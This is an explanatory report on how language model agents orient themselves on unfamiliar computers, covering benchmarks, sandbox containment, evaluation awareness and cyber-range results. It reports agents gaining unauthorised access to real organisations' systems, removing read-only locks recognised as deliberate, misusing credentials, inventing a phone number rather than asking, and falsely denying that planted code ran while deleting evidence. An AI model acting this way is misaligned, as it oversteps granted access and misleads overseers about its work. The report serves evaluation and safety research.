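# How well language model agents find their way around unfamiliar computers and networks

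## What an agent has to work out about a computer it has never seen

A language model agent is a language model that operates a computer by issuing an action, reading the result, and repeating until it finishes the task or runs out of time. Companies use agents to write software, look after servers and fill in forms. Researchers use them to measure what a model could do for an attacker. In much of this work, the agent starts on a machine it has been told little about. It has to work out what the machine is, what it can access from there, what its task allows, and whether the system is real or a test. This process is called orientation.

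How well agents orient themselves matters for safety as well as usefulness. Developers test their strongest models inside sandboxes, restricted computing environments meant to limit what an agent can see and affect, and the people who build them have to guess how much an agent will find out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described four incidents in which models under test gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems over an internet connection left open by mistake.

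### How an agent acts and what it gets back

On its own, a language model only writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), turns some of that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which a program sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results, and repeats. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold appends every result to one growing list of messages, and the model works from that list at each step. An agent can therefore draw only on that list, any notes it has saved, and what the model learned in training.

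Most agents that work on servers type commands. In the set-up that Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents, the model writes a command, and the developer's application runs it and returns the printed output. The session stays open between commands, so a file that the agent creates at the first step is still there at the tenth. Training methods for such agents typically cap the number of turns. *Endless Terminals* (2026), for example, allows 16 per attempt, so every turn an agent spends finding out where it is leaves one fewer for the task.

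Other agents work through the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point and typing. The model has no direct connection to the desktop, so it gives the application a position on the screen and the application performs the click. The application may reply only "OK", and unless it attaches a new screenshot, the model has to request one to see what the click did.

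An agent sees only part of what is happening on a computer, whether it works from screenshots or typed commands. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) distinguishes the observation, which may be a single screenshot of the window in front, from the state of the computer, which includes every running program. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a file, which changes the machine but may print nothing informative.

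How much the agent learns therefore depends partly on the scaffold. *SWE-agent* (2024) called this layer the "agent-computer interface" and argued that it should report the effects of recent actions without giving the model too much detail. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 89 command-line tasks with two scaffolds. It solved 71.9% with one and 34.5% with the other, so a score for orientation reflects both the model and the scaffold.

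### Accounts, credentials and walls

Most servers share a basic arrangement. Information is stored in files, which are kept in folders. Each running program, called a process, runs under a user account, and each file has permissions that determine which accounts may read, change or run it. An administrator account can override nearly all of these permissions. The network connects the machine to others, usually through filters that allow only some connections. Credentials are passwords, keys and similar secrets that prove an identity, and a computer generally cannot distinguish the rightful holder of a credential from anyone else who has it. An agent that finds a credential in a file may therefore be able to act as another person, or on another machine.

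An agent runs on a computer as a process under a user's account. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with that user's full authority. They compared 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks with their counterparts in agents and found 65 missing, most of them protections. Rules in the prompt are not a substitute for these protections. A sound access check must be verifiable and impossible to bypass or tamper with, and by their analysis prompt rules meet none of these conditions.

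Operators who want a firmer limit use a sandbox, meaning any setup that confines the agent. It may consist of a container, a virtual machine, a network filter or several of these at once. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. It should stop the program from seeing or altering the rest of the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Engineers generally regard it as the stronger boundary because an agent that takes complete control of that operating system still has to get past the simulation software. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs its container breakout tests inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still cut off from real infrastructure.

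*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) covers four sources of weakness in containers: misconfigurations, which are settings that give more access than the owner intended; privileges granted by mistake; flaws in the operating system kernel that containers share with the host; and weaknesses in the software that starts and manages containers. The first two come from human error, and stronger isolation would not fix a mistake such as a network connection that the operator forgot to close.

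Agents often discover a computer's limits when an action is blocked. Davidovich and colleagues restricted network access, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights without telling the agents, who saw an ordinary error message when they hit a limit. Under the strictest settings, about a third of the trials with complete records (675 of 2,051) included at least one blocked action. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for trials that hit the limit on administrator rights, so some agents kept trying the network long after the first refusal.

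### Four questions

To orient itself, an agent has to work out what system it is on, what it can reach, what it is allowed to do, and whether the system is real. These questions need different kinds of evidence.

An agent can mostly work out what a system is by reading version numbers, folder names and lists of installed programs. To find out what it can reach from that system, it has to try connections, since a listed one may be dead and an unlisted one may work. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an experiment in which researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to learn what it could. It identified the institute by name, the cloud provider and the full name of an employee. Because the researchers had asked it to investigate, the result is evidence of ability but offers little evidence of what an agent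 would look into unprompted.

Permission is harder to work out, because much of the evidence is outside the machine, in the task, the owner's intentions and sometimes a notice. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check the free disk space on a server. Their credentials worked, but there was a notice at login that automated agents were not welcome. In a small first experiment, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials. When its instructions added that the owner had authorised the check, it went ahead in four of five. In a larger comparison, four of the five models withdrew in 55% to 100% of the trials in which they received the notice, and the fifth mostly failed to engage with it. These models are now old, but the experiments clearly separate being able to use a server from being permitted to use it.

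An agent can't tell from any single observation whether a system is real, because a good simulation returns the same output as the real system, so it has to weigh many small signs. OpenClaw concluded that it was in a test from the nature of its deployment and what it knew of AISI's work. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. AISI points out that removing the telltale details may do little to hide the test, since an oddly empty machine is also a clue.

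An agent can answer one of these questions well and another badly. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, then assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of a fictional target. It was right about reality and wrong about permission. Claude Mythos 5, in another, found its way around the public internet well enough to open accounts and publish software there, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. (Anthropic now cautions against treating such statements as a record of what the model believed.)

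### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

An unfamiliar computer may be a common kind of system with unknown contents, such as a Linux server. The agent has never seen these particular files, but the model's training data includes a lot about Linux, and the usual tools are in the usual places. Or the kind of system may itself be rare in training data, such as a factory controller or an operating system a company built for itself, and the agent has to learn how the system works as well as what is on it. Or someone may have told the agent something false about an otherwise ordinary system.

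Tests mostly use common systems whose contents are unknown to the agent. Davidovich and colleagues built each trial from an image (a stored copy of a prepared machine) supplied with the benchmark. *Endless Terminals* uses standard containers, and Anthropic's example desktop is Linux with Firefox and LibreOffice. Capture-the-flag challenges (security exercises solved by finding a hidden piece of text) and cyber ranges (simulated networks for attack exercises) also tend to use common systems. This is probably because a designer can copy a standard image thousands of times and write a program to mark the answers, whereas a rare system may need special hardware and a specialist to run it. High scores on these tests are therefore good evidence that an agent can explore a normal server, but much weaker evidence that it can explore a factory controller.

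False information causes a different problem. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. When a web page loads in that situation, the agent can conclude either that the prompt is wrong or that the page is fake, and more skill with Linux would not help it tell which. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

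### A report that fails at night

Suppose a shop's server produces a sales report every night, but none has arrived since Monday's. An employee gives an agent a login and asks it to find out why the reports stopped. The employee wants the problem explained but not fixed, and does not say which files the agent may read.

| What the agent observes | What it can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
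| The system is a common version of Linux | The usual tools and folders are probably there | Whether this is a physical machine, a virtual machine or a container |
| Its account is an ordinary one, in a group called "reports" | It can probably read the reports and cannot administer the server | Whether the employee wants it to read everything the group can |
| The report job starts at 2 a.m. under a different account | Running the job by hand might give a different result | Whether the job has started at all since Monday |
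| The folder holds years of full reports, then empty files from Tuesday on | The job starts and then fails; the server is probably in real use | What goes wrong, and whether someone made up the old files for a test |
| The disk has plenty of free space | A full disk is unlikely to be the cause now | Whether the disk was full during the night |
| The server refuses access to the job's log file | This account may not read the log | Whether the owner locked it on purpose or by oversight |

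The refusal doesn't show the agent what is in the log or why it is locked. The agent may also be unable to tell whether the scaffold or the operating system refused, because the scaffold can run its own permission check before the operating system does.

The agent could report what it has found so far and ask for either access or the last few lines of the log. This takes time, but only by asking can the agent find out whether the lock is deliberate. It could also look for another source that it is allowed to use. Suppose the job writes a short summary for the "reports" group, and Tuesday's summary records that the database rejected the job's password. That very likely answers the question, and the agent can say so while making clear that it has not seen the log. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for agents, offers both responses as settings: "Ask", in which the agent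 requests the permission, and "Skip", in which it suggests a route that avoids the resource or asks how to proceed.

An agent that is refused access to a log could read a summary of it instead, or it could work around the refusal by changing the log's permissions or borrowing an administrator's password from a nearby file. Either way, it might reach the same answer. To check whether an option is acceptable, the agent can suppose that the owner locked the log deliberately, perhaps because it contains customers' names. Reading the summary would still be fine, but borrowing the password would not. A copy of the log in a backup folder that every account can read is a harder case, because the owner may well not have meant to allow access. An agent that is unsure should ask.

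Agents do not reliably make this distinction. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and continued them with another model playing both the user and the computer. When the agent tried to edit a file it needed, it found that the file was read-only. The three models tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Much of that could be innocent, since a read-only file can look like a broken setting, so Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With the rule, two of the models never got around the protection, but the third, Kimi K3, still did in 13 sessions. Misreading the lock therefore explains much of the behavior, but not all of it. In one session without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection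 and removed it anyway.

Agents misused a colleague's credential much less often, in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, though in some sessions the agent never came across the credential.

### Breakout, open route and out-of-scope action

Reports of agents "escaping" often run together three kinds of event.

In a breakout, an agent exploits a flaw in a sandbox to get past a working boundary. For example, an agent in a container might use a fault in the container software to read the host's private files.

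An open route is a way out that someone left open, on purpose or by mistake. If a technician forgets to disconnect a test machine from the office network, for example, an agent on that machine can load a page from the staff website without defeating any safeguard. Anthropic makes this distinction in its own reviews, counting sandbox escapes separately from misconfigurations. It says the models in its July disclosures had no need to "hack out" of anything.

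An out-of-scope action is one that the task does not authorise. Scope is the set of systems and actions that the task covers, and it can be much narrower than what the agent can reach. For example, an agent asked to check the settings of one web server might have a login that works across the whole company. If it also opens the payroll system, that action is out of scope, whether or not a sandbox is involved.

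An agent may use an open route without acting outside its scope, for instance by downloading a tool that the task permits. It may also go far out of scope without breaking out of its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and none of the agents tried to break out.

Scope is also the one limit that an agent cannot discover by testing what it can access, so someone has to state it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state it in every prompt, and to write it as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false.

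## Ordinary tasks at the command line and on the desktop

An agent must find the right files, programs and records before it can repair a server or file an expense claim. Tests of such everyday work mostly record whether the agent finished the job, so a low score may mean that the agent could not find what it needed or that the job was hard for other reasons.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line. Each task has an instruction, its own container, and a program that checks the result. In one task, the agent must fit two peaks in a laboratory measurement of graphene and write the resulting numbers to a file. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model needs to understand the state of the computer, including its files and running processes, and plan steps that nobody has spelled out.

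The current Terminal-Bench task set dates from August 2026 and has 66 tasks in fields such as software, science, security and hardware. Agents get eight hours for each task and have internet access. The developers simply tell them not to look up solutions, and call this "surprisingly effective". They give no human baseline.

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). These gaps are too small to rank the models, since Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page from one of the benchmark's sponsors, reports margins of error of roughly three points either way. Scores on that page rise quickly with newer models, from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, to 64.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The best agents now solve most of the older tasks. Leading models scored below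 65% when *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.64% on a repaired version of those tasks, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this is orientation. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 but only 33.8% of those in version 3.0. Both versions put the agent in an unfamiliar container, but the newer tasks include circuit designs, formal proofs and engineering drawings, so most of the drop probably comes from harder work. Orientation could still account for some of it, because version 3.0 also introduced networks of several containers.

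Faulty tasks caused some of the agents' failures. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and most of the agents it compared then scored higher.

### OSWorld

OSWorld tests agents on a desktop. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by LLM Stats, the original version had 369 tasks, and people could complete about 72% of them while the best early model completed 12%. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on a later version, OSWorld-Verified. Those tasks were short, taking a person a median of about two minutes.

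*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced the earlier tasks with 108 longer ones. The main measure of human performance is the time a skilled person takes, which is about 1.6 hours for the median task. The agent works with ordinary desktop programs and with 31 websites that the developers built to stand in for email, banking, team chat and similar services. Each desktop already contains a fictional user's files, messages and past records. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in some it can ask a simulated user questions.

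An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and each task has about 27 on average. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. The top score Snorkel AI now lists is 44.33%, by Claude Opus 5.

These tasks reveal more about orientation than Terminal-Bench does, because many require the agent to find information it wasn't given. In one, the agent files an expense claim and needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. The developers label 43 of the 108 tasks as depending on unstated information. Agents scored worst on these and on tasks that involved tracking many items, reconciling conflicting records or keeping up with changes. Agents did look around a lot, though. The developers divided the attempts into five-step stretches and found that the three most common activities were making sense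 of the screen, working out what a tool does and extracting information. These made up about 42% of the total, compared with 10% for carrying out the work.

Of the tasks that a person could finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for agents. Some difficulties come from the way the agent sees the computer. In one booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so when the agent clicks where the close button was in its screenshot, the pop-up is already somewhere else.

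### When the computer is not as expected

High scores on standard tasks may also partly reflect training on similar tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Terminal-Bench runs on Harbor, which they cite as a platform that developers use for both benchmarking and training. This does not show that any developer trained on the test tasks themselves, but leaks are a real risk. The Terminal-Bench developers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

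Changing something an agent takes for granted can help show whether it can find its way around or is relying on what it already knows. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a test that renames an agent's tools and returns an error if the agent uses an old name. The agent should cope if it reads its instructions and fail if it relies on memorised names.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took command-line tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and looked for assumptions behind its solutions, for example that it could write to a certain folder or that a tool behaved in the usual way. They then changed the computer to make one assumption false, left the instruction as it was, and ran seven models five times on each task.

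| Source of the tasks | Task pairs | Average of seven models, original | Average of seven models, altered | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

Models that scored well on the original tasks did not always score well on the altered ones. On the Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi 2.6 on the original versions (94.5% to 92.7%) but much lower on the altered versions (61.9% to 74.7%).

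The weaker models often noticed that something was wrong but did not work out what. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 55.3%. These figures are approximate because another copy of GPT-5.5 did the labelling. When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instruction, the models recovered on average 71.7% of the performance they had lost. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding out what had changed and replanning mid-task.

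The drops are large partly because of how Singh and colleagues chose the changes. They kept a change only if it made the original solution fail and GPT-5.5 could still solve the task at least once. Many real differences between computers would not matter to the agent. The results show what happens when an important assumption fails, but not how often that happens in practice. The models are also older than today's best.

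A training experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence about familiarity, at least for one small model, Qwen3-8B. Training on ordinary tasks raised its score from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original Endless Terminals tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones. When half the training tasks had altered environments, the model scored 27.6% on the altered test tasks and did about as well as before on the originals.

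Singh and colleagues cite several similar tests from 2026 that alter tools, files or running conditions. Which change does the most harm seems to depend on the task. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which altered the information given to agents but not the computer itself, found that on one benchmark, removing details from the user's request was by far the most harmful change. On another, several kinds of change were about equally harmful, with incorrect procedures slightly more harmful than the rest. But all of these studies modify familiar environments, so they offer little evidence about rare systems.

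### Getting an app through Apple's review

Kapoor and colleagues argue for supplementing benchmarks with a few long, real-world tasks. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was meant to be easy, but the agent also had to deal with certificates, accounts, compliance forms and a review process that it did not control, which was the difficult part.

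The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw. It had administrator rights and screen control on a macOS virtual machine, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. It worked mainly through the command line and a browser. When a command stalled because macOS required a click to confirm it, the agent took a screenshot and clicked the confirmation. In about 45 minutes, it built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app to Apple. Apple approved the app ten days later.

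People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple's rules required some of them, for example by blocking simulated clicks on two-factor login prompts, and another was needed because OpenClaw crashed. The fifth came when the agent lost track of the credentials for the Apple developer account and asked for help. It had the skill to continue, since it then found a key stored on the machine and used that instead.

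The logs also show that when a form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking. Apple's approval of the app gave no sign of this. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

This was a single run, after two rehearsals and about eight hours of human preparation. It shows that an agent can find its way through a long, bureaucratic process on a Mac, but not how often one would succeed.

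### A local file in place of a trusted one

In the altered tasks, a wrong assumption usually made something fail. An agent gets no such warning when the work continues normally despite the mistake. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case.

Programs often load modules, which are ready-made files of code. If a file in the working folder has the same name as a trusted module, the computer may load the local file instead, which is called module shadowing. The local file can run its own code and then load the real module, so the user's task still succeeds. Yang and colleagues planted a harmless file of this kind, which wrote a marker to the disk, and gave agents a simple data-processing task. They ran 15 models six times each, for 90 trials. In half the trials the file imitated a module that programs usually load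 by name (direct shadowing), and in the rest it imitated one that other modules load in the background (indirect shadowing).

| What happened | Direct (45 trials) | Indirect (45 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the planted file before the file's code had run | 40 | 40 |
| The agent stated that the file would replace the trusted module | 22 | 7 |
| The agent took an effective precaution | 19 | 6 |
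| The planted code ran | 23 | 39 |

Agents nearly always found the file but were much less likely to work out what it would do, especially when they had to trace how one module loads another. The planted code still ran in 10 of the 29 trials in which the agent had explained the mechanism, compared with 52 of the other 61. One agent wrote that it should not run the file, then used a library that loaded it. Others ran it deliberately to test their theory.

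GPT-6 Astra was the only model for which the code never ran, and it did not voice any concern about the file in its six trials. It always worked from a different folder, where the planted file could not interfere. A safe habit can evidently protect an agent that shows no sign of having noticed the danger. (Models also differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal, so silence does not prove that a model missed it.)

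The agents' reporting was poor. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the agent expressed some awareness of a risk in 46 of them. Agents mentioned the issue in only 13 final reports, and in three of those they falsely denied that the code had run. In one of the three, independent logs recorded 19 executions. In 10 trials the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, so the final state of the disk was also misleading.

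Yang and colleagues ran three trials per model in each condition and used only one scaffold, so their results cannot rank models reliably. Their finding about reports is better supported, because they checked each report against a record that the agent could not alter.

### When access is refused

Ordinary access restrictions, such as a locked file or a blocked connection, are easier to notice than a planted module, but the agent still has to decide how to respond. Davidovich and colleagues saw some agents keep retrying a blocked network. In Lim and Neo's sessions, agents usually got around a read-only file unless an explicit rule forbade it.

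The closest figures for desktop work come from *OSWorld 2.0*, which reviewed 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted an application's hidden data in about 14%. *OSWorld 2.0* describes this as a reaction to obstacles and criticises the agents for not stopping to ask. In one attempt, an agent met an unexpected prompt and repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, ignoring the program's warnings about recovering documents.

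These figures cover obstacles of every kind, so they don't measure how often agents respond this way to refusals in particular. Not every shortcut is a violation, either. GPT-5.5 did most of its work through code and files anyway, and many users would be happy for an agent to read a spreadsheet without opening it on the screen, though they might object if it pulled private data out of the browser.

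Tests can also reward the wrong response. Singh and colleagues give the example of a folder that has become read-only, and they count an agent as adapting successfully if it restores write access and finishes the task. That is reasonable if the lock is a fault, but on a working server it could override an administrator's decision. A high score for adaptation therefore does not show that an agent can tell a fault from a prohibition, and training on such tasks could teach it to treat both alike.

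Agents sometimes fail to ask the user for information they need. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application for a visa document instead of asking for the missing financial evidence.

### Typical errors

False assumptions do the most harm when the agent keeps relying on them after they have failed. In the altered command-line tasks, the weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed and tended to give up early. The stronger models took one or two extra turns on average and used them to find the cause of the failure.

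Agents also lose track of things they once knew. In an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, chat messages change the budget and the approved suppliers while the agent is working. Agents tended to treat these messages as irrelevant and carry on with the old plan. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one person's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. The benchmark's developers attribute part of the problem to memory, since agents often keep important details only in their compressed reasoning, where those details can disappear over hundreds of steps.

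Agents do not always act on information, even when it is accurate. One agent noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

Many agents also declare success too early. They submit a form without checking the fields, or produce a computer model of a metal bracket that looks right but has the wrong dimensions. No model in the OSWorld 2.0 study spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. This helps explain why agents could earn about half the available credit while finishing so few tasks. None of the models plotted completed any task that takes a person more than about two and three-quarter hours.

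## Capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks

In a security test, unlike on an ordinary desktop or server, the designer has put the goal behind protections that the agent has to get through. The two common kinds of test are the capture-the-flag challenge, which usually involves a single system, and the cyber range, which involves several.

### How a challenge works

The designer of a capture-the-flag challenge builds a system with a weakness and hides a piece of text, the flag, where the agent should be able to read it only by exploiting that weakness. The agent gets a short description, a connection to the system and some tools. A program compares the agent's answer with the flag. The flag is normally too long and random to guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the agent got in. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each challenge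 several times and report the average success rate.

Suppose the target is a fictional library's online catalogue, and the flag is in a file that visitors should not be able to open. The agent has to work out what software runs the catalogue, which pages exist besides the ones it can see, and which pages behave strangely. Most of these leads will come to nothing. The agent needs the technical skill to exploit a weakness only after it has found one, and a highly skilled agent can still fail by spending all its time on the wrong page. A score therefore reflects both how well the agent searches an unknown system and how much it knows about security.

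Finding a weakness is easier in a capture-the-flag challenge than on a real server because the agent can assume the designer put one there to be found. Most challenges are also small enough for an agent to examine nearly everything. A real server may have no weakness the agent can reach, and the agent has no clear sign of when to give up.

AISI has about 95 challenges, in areas such as cryptography, websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It sorts them into four levels by how much experience a person would need to solve them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the highest, "expert", corresponds to at least ten years' experience. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses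 a subset of 70 challenges, only eight of which are at expert level.

### AISI's results

In 2023, the best models could complete challenges at the second-lowest level, "apprentice". No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

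GPT-5.5 reached about the same level within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on AISI's findings, gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. It is unclear why Mythos Preview's score is lower than the 73% AISI first published. On challenges one level easier, GPT-5.5 scored 99%, so the easier challenges no longer separate the strongest models.

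AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each challenge would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

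The measure is now close to its upper limit. AISI has only six challenges that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could use. But GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level challenges, so the challenges that take people longest are evidently not always the hardest for a model. The time estimates are also rough, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the challenges and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

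Models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading proprietary models. In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model it had tested, performed about as well on these challenges as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

### How much effort a model may spend

Evaluators give each attempt a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may read and write. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per challenge when comparing new models with old ones, up to 50 million for its harder challenges, and 100 million for its simulated networks.

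These token limits strongly affect the results. AISI says the 2.5-million-token limit, together with its simple scaffold, artificially lowers success rates. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task must be before they start to fail. In its work on simulated networks, models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, concluded that evaluators need high token limits to see what recent models can do. In a later study, AISI found that raising the limits also changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving.

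Orientation probably explains part of this. Every page an agent reads and every dead end it explores uses up tokens, so a small budget may run out while the agent is still looking around. More tokens help only if the agent learns from what it has already tried. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. This fits the results from altered command-line tasks, where weaker models more often repeated failed approaches.

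These token budgets cost little compared with an expert's time. At the prices AISI used, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who fails at one budget could easily afford a larger one. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not succeed with that budget and scaffold.

### Finding a weakness and using it

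An agent may fail a challenge because it never finds the weakness or because it can't exploit the weakness it finds. To tell these apart, an evaluator can run the same challenge twice, once with only the goal and once with guidance about where the weakness is. If the agent does much better with guidance, its main difficulty is finding the weakness. If it fails both times, it probably lacks the skill to exploit the weakness.

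Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* allows a rougher version of this comparison, because its three sets of tests range from narrowly defined tasks to open-ended ones. The Atomic Challenges are well-defined tasks that each test a particular skill. CyScenarioBench consists of long operations in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. FrontierCyber gives the agent a goal on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted weakness or prepared route.

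| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
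| FrontierCyber, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting a weakness in a well-defined setting, but solved only 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges. Part of the difference may be that an agent has far more to examine in a real product, with no assurance that there is anything to find. Developers have also often spent years fixing flaws in widely used software, so those that remain may be harder to exploit as well as to find. Measuring how much each factor matters would require comparing a guided and an unguided attempt on the same target.

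The difficulty labels are predictions by specialists at Irregular, and they did not match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

FrontierCyber also provides some of the clearest evidence that an agent can investigate a system without clues to follow. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system and one in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. In a challenge on a mobile phone, it worked out how the relevant components behaved and tested its idea on its own data before touching the target. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected companies and projects. However, Irregular had switched off the browser's own sandbox, so the browser flaw alone would not have given an attacker full control of an ordinary browser.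 GPT-6 Astra also did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios, but it was not reliable, with an average success rate of 59%.

### From single challenges to networks

AISI originally adapted public capture-the-flag challenges for its tests. According to the summary of *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by staff member Ghanem (2025), it moved towards building its own networks because such challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. A real attack also joins many steps across several machines, while even an expert-level challenge tests a few skills in isolation.

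An agent on a network has to orient itself repeatedly, because each machine it gets into has its own accounts and files and may have connections that the previous machine lacked. A password from one machine may work on another several hours later, but the agent has to remember it to use it. Agents on long desktop tasks often lost track of such details.

#### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network has about 20 machines in four parts. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login. It must find weaknesses, obtain credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

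| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full solves in 10 attempts | True success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | about 22 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, as later reported | not given | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 | 31% to 83% |

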